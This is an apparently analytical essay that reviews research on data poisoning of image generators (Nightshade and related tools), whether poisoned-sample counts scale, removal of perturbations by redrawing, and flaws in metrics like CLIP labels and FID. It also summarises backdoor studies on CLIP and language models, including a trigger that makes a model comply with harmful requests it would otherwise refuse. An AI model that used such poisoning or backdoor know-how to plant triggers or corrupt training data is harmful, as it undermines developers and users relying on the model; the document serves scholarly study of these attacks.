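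Someone who poisons images has the same disadvantage, since a developer can choose new processing after collecting them. But the poisoner needs to succeed only once, with whatever processing the developer uses, while an artist needs protection against everyone who might download the picture.

### Redrawing the whole picture

Pleimling and colleagues removed perturbations with general-purpose image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a text instruction. In one test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style among its top three matches for only 1.3% of the outputs. When a model called FLUX redrew the paintings before training, the figure was 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for a specialised removal method. However, CLIP ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the outputs after FLUX's redrawing. The comparison doesn't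 include a model trained on unprotected paintings, so it is unclear how close 74.6% is to a full recovery.

They also tested SIREN, which adds a faint coating that fine-tuned models learn and reproduce, so that owners can trace the use of their pictures. SIREN detected the coating in every output when the training pictures had not been redrawn, but in only 1.6% of outputs when the pictures had first gone through FLUX. This is direct evidence that processing can stop a model from learning a faint pattern.

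Designing a perturbation to survive redrawing seems much harder than designing one to survive compression. Pleimling and colleagues included a redrawing model in the optimisation for a tool that protects faces from manipulation, but the protection survived on only about 3 of 17 pictures. The same approach failed for SIREN. These were limited attempts on two tools, so a better method may exist.

Redrawing works even though it often moves the picture further from the original. The protected Van Gogh paintings typically differed from the originals by 13 brightness steps per colour value, and the redrawn ones by about 27. These figures are converted from the image-quality scores.

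Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern when they used diffusion models to clean altered pictures before classifying them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, cleaning increased the average Euclidean distance to the unaltered picture from 1.08 to 3.64. A measure of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Cleaning also increased the distance when the pictures contained random noise instead of designed perturbations.

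Liu and Wei's explanation is that the diffusion model adds random changes much larger than the perturbation and also shrinks small differences between pictures. When they kept the random choices fixed, a cloud of slightly different versions of one picture shrank from a radius of about 1 to 0.24. Cleaning therefore leaves the picture with a larger total change, but one that is mostly random and no longer aimed at a particular network.

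Liu and Wei studied classifiers, but a picture that a classifier labels correctly may still be poor training data. Wu and colleagues had this problem when they applied DiffPure, an older cleaning method that uses a pixel-based diffusion model, to a whole fine-tuning set. It reduced false captions from their adapted attack to 1.7%, but it damaged the clean pictures so much that the average match between pictures and their new captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24. The usual match filter would have discarded over a quarter of the dataset.

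Newer models damage the pictures less. In the SIREN test, pictures redrawn by FLUX had an LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the originals, compared with 0.22 for DiffPure. The remaining obstacle is computing time. Wu and colleagues needed more than 26 days on one graphics card to clean 50,000 pictures with DiffPure, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, one card would take about 850 years to clean 600 million pictures. A developer could reduce the time by using many faster cards, or by cleaning only pictures that a detector has flagged.

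## Do the sample counts carry over to full-scale training?

Shan and colleagues got Nightshade's counts of 50 to 200 images by training small models from scratch and by updating large, already trained models on a small batch of new pictures. Neither kind of training run mixed the poisoned images with hundreds of millions of clean ones. The study's scaling result suggests that a run of that size would take about 20,000 images to poison an average concept, though this estimate is very rough.

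### What a hundred images compete with

The batch of new pictures for the large models had 100,000 pairs according to the study's main text and 50,000 according to its appendix. The table shows how many clean dog pictures a batch would contain, calculated by assuming that "dog" goes with 0.1% of the pictures, as in LAION-Aesthetic. The share may differ in LAION-5B, the larger collection that supplied the batches.

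| Clean pictures in the training run | Clean dog pictures | Poisoned share of dog pictures, with 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 9% |
| 600 million | 600,000 | 0.02% |

So in the update, a hundred poisoned images are at least half of all the dog pictures. Including related words such as "puppy" doesn't change this much. The large models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures out of about 600 million, or 0.16%. At that rate, a batch of 100,000 would contain about 160 related pictures, and a hundred poisoned images would make up 38% of the combined total.

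Clean pictures from earlier training protect a concept much less than those in the current batch, so the effect of poisoned images depends heavily on batch size. A batch of 10 million would contain about 10,000 clean dog pictures, and the same hundred poisoned images would be about 1% of the dog pictures.

Small updates do happen. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI, Scenario and Lensa, which train public models further on data tailored to their own products. But an attacker who posts pictures on the web can't choose which batch of training data they end up in, and a company that selects data for a particular product may never collect them.

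### Two per cent of the clean images

Shan and colleagues also added varying numbers of clean pictures related to a concept to the training set of the model trained from scratch, and measured how many Nightshade images they needed for a success rate above 90%. The number of Nightshade images grew linearly with the number of clean pictures and averaged 2% of it.

Linear growth is what one would expect if the attack depends on the poisoned share of a concept's pictures. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the $N$ clean training pictures relate to the concept, and the attack works once the poisoned share reaches $e^*$. The number of poisoned images it needs is then

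$$m = \frac{e^*}{1-e^*}\,fN$$

which doubles whenever the dataset doubles. A test of the dirty-label attack on 15 kinds of object points the same way. The attack worked less well on more common objects, and its success followed the number of related pictures more closely than the number captioned with the word itself.

Two per cent of 986,000 is about 20,000, or 200 times the usual figure of 100. Here is the same calculation for some words common in Midjourney prompts, assuming a dataset of 600 million pictures.

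| Concept | Related clean pictures | 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| anime | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| average concept in the Nightshade study | 986,000 | 20,000 |
| sculpture | 5.9 million | 118,000 |
| portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

A determined group might manage 1,400 pictures of aliens, but 394,000 portraits would be much harder. Even so, an attack that needed 20,000 images would use only about one in 30,000 of the images in the training dataset.

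### Why the estimate could be too low

The 2% figure doesn't fit easily with the study's main results. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean pictures per concept, 2% of which is 45. But 50 Nightshade images succeeded only 70 to 80% of the time, and 200 succeeded 96% of the time when the attacker had computed the perturbations on the same model. The number needed for 90% success therefore seems to be between 50 and 200, or 2 to 9% of the clean pictures. With 986,000 clean pictures, the same percentages would be 22,000 to 87,000 images.

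The size of the original dataset is also uncertain. Shan and colleagues say Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on about 600 million images, but in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) say version 2.1 was trained on LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion. If related images are equally common in the larger set, an average concept has 9.6 million of them, and 2% of those is about 190,000. Stability AI trained SDXL on an internal dataset, so nobody outside the company can check its size.

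These counts also include only the poisoned images that reach the training set, not all those uploaded. Shan and colleagues expect developers to fail to collect a large portion of the poisoned images on the web. If a match filter also removed 47% of the poisoned images collected, as in their test, developers would have to collect about 38,000 for 20,000 to remain.

### Why it could be too high

A poisoned share of 2% is surprisingly small for an attack that ruins nine pictures in ten. If the outputs followed the weighted share of each kind of picture, one poisoned image would have to count as much as 450 clean ones. Very uneven concept frequencies could make this weight look larger than it is, but they probably don't explain most of it. Shan and colleagues found that 300 poisoned images raised the caption frequency of over 91% of the attacked concepts by less than 30%, so those concepts must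 each have had more than 1,000 clean pictures. Their frequencies vary less than those of the ten Midjourney words, so estimates based on those words probably exaggerate the effect of uneven frequencies.

Nobody has established why the poisoned images have so much influence, so nobody knows whether it would stay the same with 400 times as many clean pictures. It could well increase, because a network that has seen hundreds of thousands of dogs learns very little from another ordinary dog photo. If the influence of clean pictures grew only with the square root of their number, an attack that needs 100 poisoned images against 2,260 clean ones would need about 2,100 against 986,000. The linear result is evidence against such a slow rise in the number of poisoned images needed, but only over the range that Shan and colleagues tested.

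The number needed could also have a fixed part. Suppose an attack needs 100 images plus 1% of the clean ones. That would be 5% of the clean pictures when there are 2,260, 2% when there are 10,000, and barely more than 1% when there are 986,000. The estimate for full-scale training would then be about 10,000 instead of 20,000. (The numbers are invented, but they show how an average of 2% could fit with a higher share in the main experiment.)

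Full-scale models can learn from a few hundred pictures. Verma and colleagues estimated how many pictures of a person or an art style Stable Diffusion needs before it can imitate them. For 400 concepts in each of four sets, they generated 1,000 images per concept and looked for the number of training pictures at which the resemblance suddenly increased.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
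|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Versions 1.1 and 1.5 learned from a dataset of 2.3 billion pairs, so a few hundred pictures can still have an effect at that scale. But a celebrity's name has few competing meanings, while an attacker who wants "dog" to mean "cat" has to overcome hundreds of thousands of correctly captioned pictures.

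These thresholds suggest that the 2% rule fails for very rare concepts. Under that rule, six poisoned images would be enough for an artist with 300 pictures, but the model usually needs far more images than that to learn a style. There is probably a minimum number, though it could be below 112 because a poisoned image only has to link the name to something the model can already draw.

The study involved no poisoning, and it compared different people and styles instead of varying the number of pictures of the same person or style. Verma and colleagues had to assume that all the concepts in a set are equally easy to learn and that every picture counts equally. They found exceptions to the second assumption. For example, the model imitated Cacee Cobb poorly despite 706 training pictures, probably because she was alone in only six of them. This supports the idea behind Nightshade that a model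 learns more from clear, consistent pictures than from the same number of cluttered ones.

A direct answer would require a series of full-scale training runs. Verma and colleagues estimate that such a series would cost about $10 million for a single concept, which is why they worked with finished models.

### Why CLIP and language models need so few examples

Research on other models often finds that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, stamped a small checkerboard patch on training pictures and gave them captions about an unrelated object, so that CLIP would link any picture with the patch to that object. With 300 poisoned pictures, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, it weakened at 2 and 3 million, so the size of the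 training set made little difference only when there were enough poisoned pictures.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes attacks that poison the captions CLIP is trained on. With the poisoned share held constant, the attack success rate rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off. This fits with success depending on the number of poisoned examples.

Other results on CLIP are less consistent with a constant number of poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis also tried to make the model mislabel one particular picture. Three poisoned examples in a dataset of 3 million worked 40% of the time, while 15 in a different dataset of 15 million worked only 20%. The larger dataset also has noisier captions, so its size may not be the only reason for the lower success rate.

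*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes an attack on a dataset of 400 million captioned pictures. The researchers chose ten pictures and a wrong label for each, such as "apple". For each one, they replaced 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned that label with copies of the chosen picture. The attack worked for six of the ten in the one model they trained. They didn't test whether fewer copies would have been enough. The attack also replaced whole pictures, which is very different from altering them imperceptibly.

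The largest experiments on this question concern language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

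Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might offset the effect of the extra clean data. To help separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still mattered far more than their share of the training text.

These results are consistent with the linear result for Nightshade, because the clean data here contain almost no examples that would weaken the attack. No clean picture has the checkerboard patch, and ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase. In the formula above, $f$ is therefore close to zero, and adding clean data hardly changes the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the link. With an ordinary word like "dog", a larger dataset also contains more clean dog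 images, so the attacker needs more poisoned ones.

A fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues has the same feature. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. The added examples were harmless requests. The examples that directly competed with the attack were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model was supposed to refuse, and their number always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

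One should therefore be careful with broad claims. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), for example, presents as a key finding that the number of poisoned samples matters and their rate does not, but the main result it cites is the one for trigger phrases in language models. A constant number also seems plausible for a diffusion model if the attacker invents a new word. For common words, the linear result from Shan and colleagues is more relevant because it comes from an attack on ordinary concepts in a diffusion model.

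The attacks also try to teach the model different things. Producing gibberish after a trigger is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Nightshade has to replace one recognisable object with another, using pictures that still look like the first. That could easily take more examples than a trigger does, but we can't tell how many more from the existing experiments.

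### How current training changes the numbers

Developers often train image models in stages, first on a huge collection of pictures and later on a smaller, more carefully selected one. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) classes Nightshade as an attack on supervised fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples, and says poisoning attacks on text-to-image models are mostly limited to that stage.

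An attacker faces a different obstacle at each stage. A few hundred poisoned images could dominate a concept in a small final dataset, but careful selection makes it harder to get them in. The first stage draws on the open web, where anyone can post a picture, but the far larger number of clean images there dilutes the effect of the poisoned ones.

Damage from the first stage would also have to survive the later ones. A later stage with 100 million pictures would include about 100,000 pictures of dogs, and could do much more to restore the meaning of "dog" than the 200,000 clean pictures that failed to repair a poisoned model in the Nightshade study. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a trigger that made language models switch from English to German. The rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether triggers survive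 the training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Machine-written captions may also increase the number of clean pictures linked to common objects, which an attacker would have to outweigh. On the web, a photo of a dog might carry the caption "Bella at the beach", which does little to teach a model the word "dog". A captioning program would probably mention the dog. The 0.1% figure for "dog" comes from web captions, so it may be too low for newer models. Artists' names could instead become rarer in captions if the program doesn't recognise their work.

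### Deployed models

Shan and colleagues ran all their attacks on their own copies of models, and they don't claim that Nightshade has damaged any commercial service. They told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publication, but don't report how the companies responded. Microsoft's reply to Wu and colleagues concerned a captioning service, not an image generator.

Shan and colleagues count 250,000 downloads of the Nightshade app in its first five days. If each download had led to one poisoned picture in a training set, an attack that needed 20,000 pictures would need 8% of them to target the same concept. Those pictures would probably also have to push it towards the same wrong concept, because the attack relies on its images being consistent. Artists who protect their own varied work independently are unlikely to produce such a set, although Shan and colleagues suggest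 that content owners could coordinate.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* looked for real attacks in two public datasets by searching for web domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures from those in the original dataset. In CC3M, one domain matched, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, over 170 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and none looked malicious.

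That search covered pictures downloaded no later than 2022, before Nightshade existed. It would also have missed an artist who posts faintly altered work on their own website, because the domain keeps the same owner and the pictures may already be altered when first posted. The result is evidence against one method of poisoning in two older datasets, but gives little evidence about Nightshade images in the data that developers collect now.

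## How can one tell that the altered images caused the change?

Suppose a model is trained on a batch that contains altered dog photos, then draws cats when asked for dogs. The altered photos are an obvious possible cause, but further training changes any model, and the measured size of the change depends on which pictures count as wrong. The claim that nobody could see the alterations needs separate evidence.

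### Can people see the alteration?

Shan and colleagues say that Nightshade images look "visually identical" to the originals. They support this with example pictures and the LPIPS budget of 0.07, but they report no test of whether viewers could spot the difference. The survey in *Glaze* measured which changes artists would accept, so it doesn't show whether viewers could see them.

Because LPIPS averages over the whole picture, its value can also be low despite a strong local change. If sky fills a tenth of a photo and contains all of the measured change, a distance of 0.07 for the photo means 0.7 within the sky, far above the 0.2 that *Glaze* calls clearly visible. The optimisation may rarely produce such an uneven result, but the budget allows it, so smooth areas need a separate check.

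Averaging over viewers' answers can hide problems too. If one altered picture in ten is obvious and the rest are impossible to spot, viewers who guess when unsure will be right 55% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but someone scrolling through a few dozen of the altered pictures would notice several. A visibility test should give results for each picture and group together pictures with large flat areas.

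Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on generated images that is a good model for such a test. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, they collected 207,000 responses from over 1,000 paid participants, who saw one picture at a time and had to say whether it was real or generated. If experimenters did the same with altered and unaltered photos, an error rate near 50% would mean people couldn't tell them apart. Stein and colleagues also criticise a similar study for giving its participants no training period. Practice would matter here too, because people who know what a perturbation looks like will probably find it more often.

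The result would also depend on whether viewers can compare the altered photo with the original. Someone who visits a website or inspects a training set normally sees only the altered version, so a test that shows only one version is more realistic. A side-by-side test is stricter and may matter more to an artist deciding whether to publish the altered version.

### Counting a wrong picture

In Shan and colleagues' automatic test, CLIP must assign each output one label from a fixed list of either 91 objects or 30 styles. The attack counts as successful if CLIP assigns any label except the right one.

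Random noise would score very well on this test, because a classifier that picked object labels at random would choose "dog" only once in 91 tries. To measure how often an attack turned dogs into cats, one would have to count the images that the classifier labels "cat."

Similar labels can also make a correct picture count as a success for the attack. The paper's list of styles includes "Cubism", "Analytical Cubism" and "Synthetic Cubism", and also "Realism", "New Realism" and "Contemporary Realism". If the classifier chose from that list, a correct cubist painting would count as a success for the attack whenever CLIP labeled it "Analytical Cubism". Clean models fail the test less than 8% of the time, so this can't happen often on average, but it could happen much more often for a few styles.

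One can correct roughly for the errors that occur without any poisoning. Let $c$ be the failure rate of a clean model and $m$ the measured failure rate of the poisoned one. If poisoning spoils a share $q$ of the outputs and the rest fail at the old rate, then

$$m = q + (1-q)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{m-c}{1-c}$$

With $c$ at 8%, the correction barely changes a measured rate of 80%, lowering it to 78%. The correction is larger for weak effects. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept in SDXL with 100 images, moderately distant concepts failed 22% of the time, or 15% after correction.

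CLIP may also share weaknesses with the model it is used to evaluate. It labels a picture by comparing the picture's features with its text encoder's vector for each label, and Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a text encoder from CLIP. If the encoder gives two words similar vectors, the model may mix them up and CLIP may miss the error. Missed errors would lower the measured failure rates of both clean and poisoned models, so they probably distort the absolute rates more than the difference between them.

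For the human test, 185 people each rated 20 pictures on how accurately the prompt described them, using a five-point scale from "not accurate at all" to "very accurate". The two lowest ratings counted as a success for the attack. The 3,700 ratings covered 121 concepts and four models. If spread evenly, that is fewer than eight ratings for each concept in each model, even before dividing them among different numbers of poisoned images. The overall averages are therefore much more reliable than the result for any single concept.

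The five-point scale measures something slightly different from CLIP's forced choice, because a person can give a low score to a badly drawn dog. Poisoned models sometimes draw such dogs, and one example in the paper has six legs. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 55 show cats, 20 show nothing recognisable, 10 show six-legged dogs and 15 show ordinary dogs. The attack's success rate is 55% if only cats count, 75% if CLIP labels every dog correctly, and 85% if people rate the six-legged dogs as inaccurate.

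The published results depend on the choice of measure. With 50 Nightshade images, 70 to 80% of outputs were wrong. Shan and colleagues also had people rate the outputs that did show the right concept, and they judged only 20% of those usable. If both figures apply to the same models, 94 to 96% of all outputs were either wrong or unusable. However, Shan and colleagues don't give the usable share for a clean model, so it isn't clear how much of this the poisoning caused.

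Another common measure is the CLIP alignment score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt without forcing a choice between labels. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that two image models scored higher on a version of this measure than real photos with their own captions, although people rated the real photos as the best match. Small differences in the score between good models therefore mean little. The drop that Shan and colleagues measured in SDXL after hundreds of attacks was far too large to dismiss for this reason.

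### How FID works

To judge the overall quality of a model, researchers usually report FID. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, go through the calculation step by step. The program resizes all real and generated images to 299 × 299 pixels and passes them through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photos into 1,000 classes. It records 2,048 features for each image, then computes the mean and covariance of the features for each set:

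$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\hat\mu\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma+\hat\Sigma-2(\Sigma\hat\Sigma)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the real images, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are those for the generated images, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu-\hat\mu)^2+(\sigma-\hat\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the standard deviations.

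The formula uses only the mean and covariance of the features, which is enough only if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) found that the features of 30,000 photos from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, were clearly not Gaussian. They also built an artificial example in which four clusters of points move further apart while the overall mean and covariance stay the same. The calculated distance from the starting distribution remained zero throughout.

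FID is also a poor way to detect damage to one concept. If one output in 1,000 should be a dog and the model always draws a cat instead, the mean of the features moves only a thousandth of the way from dogs to cats. The score would probably change by well under a point.

### Sample size, resizing and compression

Two finite sets of images never have exactly the same mean and covariance, so FID is above zero even when both sets come from the same source. This error shrinks with more images, but it is hard to eliminate because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million separate entries to estimate. Jayasumana and colleagues point out that the error also depends on the model, so changing the number of images can change which of two models has the better score. Shan and colleagues used 20,000 generated images and Chen and colleagues used 50,000, which is one reason not to compare FIDs from the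 two studies.

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) avoids this error by comparing the two sets of features differently. *M3-Score* (2026) describes KID as far more reliable than FID for small samples, but KID uses the same Inception features and so shares their weaknesses.

Ordinary image handling can change the FID as much as a real difference between models does. Parmar and colleagues took real photos of faces and shrank them to 299 × 299 pixels with different software. The photos were the same, so the FID between the resized sets should have been close to zero. It was 4.36 for two widely used programs, one of which doesn't smooth the picture properly before shrinking it. Generated faces from StyleGAN2, a strong model at the time, had an FID of only 2.98 when the researchers resized all the images in the same way.

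Compression had an even larger effect. Parmar and colleagues saved real faces as JPEG files at a quality of 75, the default in a common image library. The compressed pictures looked the same as the originals, with a typical error of less than 3 brightness steps per colour value, yet the FID between the two sets was about 21, a bigger change than many published improvements produce.

The most important check is whether the generated and real images went through the same processing. *Learning Realistic Human Reposing using Cyclic Self-Supervision* (2021) gives an FID of 7.8 when neither set is compressed. Compressing only one set at a quality of 80 raised this to about 12, and compressing both lowered it to 6.9. Parmar and colleagues found that compressing a model's outputs improved its score from 4.00 to 3.48, because the model had trained on compressed photos and hadn't fully learned to copy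 their flaws.

This complicates research on altered images, because a model that trains on faintly altered pictures may learn to add a faint texture to its outputs. That could raise the FID even if every output still shows the right thing and looks fine to people. Such texture probably doesn't explain the results for SDXL, where poisoning 100 concepts raised the FID from 15.0 to 28.5. Only 9% of the training batch carried a perturbation, and texture on 9% of the outputs would move the mean of the features only 9% as far as texture on all of them. To explain the rise, the texture would have had to spread to most of the other outputs.

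### When FID and people disagree

Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, an image generator that refines its pictures in repeated passes. One version ran every pass, and the other stopped early. Raters compared pairs of pictures for 1,633 prompts, with the same random seeds for both versions. They preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened version 6.9%. Yet the shortened version had better FID (18.42 against 21.40) and KID scores. In another test, mildly distorting the images improved the FID, and only stronger distortions made it worse.

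The disagreement affects SDXL, the model that Shan and colleagues used for their main test of broad damage. According to *SDXL* (2023), the model had a worse FID on COCO than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, although people clearly preferred its pictures. Shan and colleagues also calculated FID against COCO. The increases they found, of more than 13 points, are still good evidence of damage, but a rise of two or three points would leave it unclear whether the pictures had become worse.

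Stein and colleagues found a similar problem across 41 models. Their participants judged diffusion models' pictures the most realistic on three of the four datasets, but older generators often had a better FID. The researchers blame the Inception features. In pictures of faces, for example, the parts that influenced FID most were usually outside the face. They propose replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied collection of pictures, and report that this removes the disagreement with human judgment.

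Later work suggests that replacing the Inception features isn't enough to fix FID. Most criticism of FID concerns those features, as *TRIG* (2026) notes, but Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, examine the reference set, the real images that generated ones are compared with. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 using between 15 and 50 denoising steps, and estimated quality with a program trained to predict human preferences. More steps generally gave better pictures. FID also improved when the reference set contained only faces, but it got worse with varied sets such as COCO and ImageNet. How the scores tracked quality still depended on the reference set when they switched to KID or to DINOv2 features.

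The two findings are compatible because Stein and colleagues compared many models, each with the dataset it had trained on, while Lee and Pak varied one setting of a single model. Lee and Pak's explanation is that FID against a varied reference set mostly follows the diversity of the generated pictures, which can fall as the individual pictures improve. *CADMA* (2026) also says that a better FID alone doesn't show whether a model's pictures became more realistic, more diverse or both. Chen and colleagues therefore had good reason to report precision and recall alongside FID.

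Jayasumana and colleagues propose a measure called CMMD, which uses features from CLIP and doesn't assume that they are Gaussian. It ranked the two versions of Muse in the same order as the raters did. But Stein and colleagues found that CLIP's features mainly reflect the few most important objects in a picture, perhaps because captions rarely describe texture. In research on poisoning, a measure based on these features should detect when a dog becomes a cat, but it could easily miss a faint texture that the model has learned from altered images.

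### Which training runs to compare

Further training can make a finished model worse even if nobody has tampered with the images. Images from the web may be blurrier or have worse captions than those the developers chose for the end of the original training, and poorly chosen settings can overwrite what the model had learned. Small differences in the training script also matter, as Hönig and colleagues found with Glaze. To attribute a change to the altered images, one needs to compare the model with a second one that went through exactly the same training with unaltered images.

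The unaltered images used for comparison should be the same photos with the same captions. Nightshade picks its photos from the 5,000 whose captions come closest to the target concept. A hundred clear, clearly captioned photos of dogs might improve a model's images of dogs if nobody altered them, so a comparison with a model that never received those photos would be slightly unfair.

A third model, trained on the same photos with random noise of equal size, can help test whether the design of the perturbation mattered. The test must specify how size is measured, because noise with the same LPIPS distance as the perturbation may be larger or smaller per pixel. Random noise also lacks the structure of a designed pattern, so a difference in results could come from that structure alone.

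A stricter control would use the Nightshade procedure with a harmless target. The experimenters would move each dog photo's features towards a different dog instead of a cat, with the same limit on how much the image can change and the same number of optimisation steps. If the model still drew dogs well after training on these photos, the choice of target must have mattered, but if it drew them badly, almost any shift in the features would be enough to cause the damage. None of the main studies seems to have tried this.

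A fourth model should train on pictures with obviously wrong captions, such as ordinary pictures of cats with captions about dogs. This shows how well the attack would work if the attacker didn't have to hide it.

| Training images | What the comparison with altered images shows | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The same images, unaltered | Whether the alteration had any effect | *Glaze*, Le and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues; Shan and colleagues for the model trained from scratch |
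| The same images with random noise | Whether the design mattered | Zhao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues |
| Unaltered images with false captions | Whether hiding the attack made it weaker or stronger | Shan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, Ding and colleagues |

Shan and colleagues report no test with random noise of equal size. They did test images altered with Glaze, and it took about 800 of them to corrupt a concept, so a perturbation that wasn't designed for this purpose was much less effective. This evidence is useful, but Glaze still targets the network's features, which random noise would not do.

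They also don't say whether the clean version of SDXL in their tables had received the same further training as the poisoned versions. This probably doesn't matter for attacks on single concepts, because concepts far from the target serve as a comparison within the poisoned model. The model still generated them well after the same extra training.

When hundreds of attacks damage every concept, the model has no undamaged concept left for comparison. However, the damage grew steadily with the number of poisoned concepts, and the same pattern appeared in the model trained from scratch, which has a proper clean baseline. Extra training therefore probably did not cause most of the damage to SDXL, but it could have caused some of it.

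Chen and colleagues' study of wrong captions is a good example of careful controls because it tests seven levels of corruption. One can therefore see whether the effect grows, shrinks or reverses as the corruption increases, which isn't possible with only two models.

### A thousand images from one model

Shan and colleagues normally generate 1,000 images from a poisoned model to measure its success rate. This gives a very precise estimate for that model, but a much less reliable guide to what would happen if somebody repeated the attack, because the result also depends on the target concept, the photos the attacker picked and the random start of training. All 1,000 images come from the same training run, so averaging over them doesn't remove the effects peculiar to that run.

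Suppose experimenters poison ten models, each for a different concept, and generate 1,000 images from each. The success rates are 40, 50, 60, 68, 74, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 95%, with an average of 73%. If they treat the 10,000 images as independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.73\times 0.27}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.44\ \text{percentage points}$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72 to 74%. But the ten rates have a standard deviation of 18.3 points. If the training run is the unit, the standard error is $18.3/\sqrt{10}\approx 5.8$ points. With only ten runs, one has to multiply this by 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from about 60 to 86%.

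The second interval is 15 times as wide as the first. The 10,000 images contain about as much information on the average success rate as 59 independent images would. Someone who had trained only the first model would have reported 40%, give or take 3 points, and someone who had trained only the last would have reported 95%, give or take 1.4 points. Both of these ranges are far from the average of 73%.

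Generating more images barely helps. With $R$ runs and $n$ images per run, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between runs and $\sigma_{\text{image}}^2$ the variance between images from the same run. Only the second term shrinks with more images. In the example, cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 per model would widen the margin of error from 13.1 to just 13.4 points. Doubling the number of models to 20 would reduce it to about 9.

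The success rates for Nightshade are averages over 121 concepts. Shan and colleagues don't say how many models they trained. If they trained a separate one for each concept, the averages come from many runs and should be fairly precise, but at eight days per model on one GPU, training 121 from scratch would have taken 968 GPU-days for each number of poisoned images. The figures for hundreds of simultaneous attacks may well come from one model each.

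FID also varies between identical training runs. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 three times on each of four versions of a face dataset, and the scores varied by 0.09 to 0.23 around averages of about 5 or 6. If two models are each trained only once, a difference of a few tenths of a point between them could therefore be due to chance.

Human ratings need similar care, because several answers from one person aren't independent. Stein and colleagues therefore calculated an error rate for each participant and compared participants. This gives a fair measure of the uncertainty due to raters, but it can't make up for having only one trained model.

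### A minimal experiment

A convincing test could start with ten concepts, picked at random from a list of common and rare ones before any training begins. For each concept, the experimenters would train four models from the same starting point, with the same script and the same clean pictures. They would also add 100 unaltered photos of the concept to the first model's training set, the same photos with random noise to the second's, the same photos with the designed perturbation to the third's, and 100 unrelated pictures with false captions to the fourth's. If the budget allows, they should train a fifth model on photos whose features they have moved towards another example of the same concept.

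Before any model is trained, viewers would practice, then look at photos from the first three sets one at a time and say whether each had been altered. The results should show how often viewers were right about each photo, with separate averages for photos with large smooth areas.

After training, all the models for a concept would generate images from the same prompts and the same starting noise, so that chance differences largely cancel out. About 100 images per model would be enough. Raters who don't know which model made an image would label it as showing the right concept, the attacker's concept, something else or nothing recognisable, and would rate its quality separately. The prompts should include related and unrelated concepts, to show how specific the damage is. For overall quality, the raters could compare pairs of images from different models. Anyone who also reports FID should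 use the same number of images, the same resizing and an uncompressed file format for every model.

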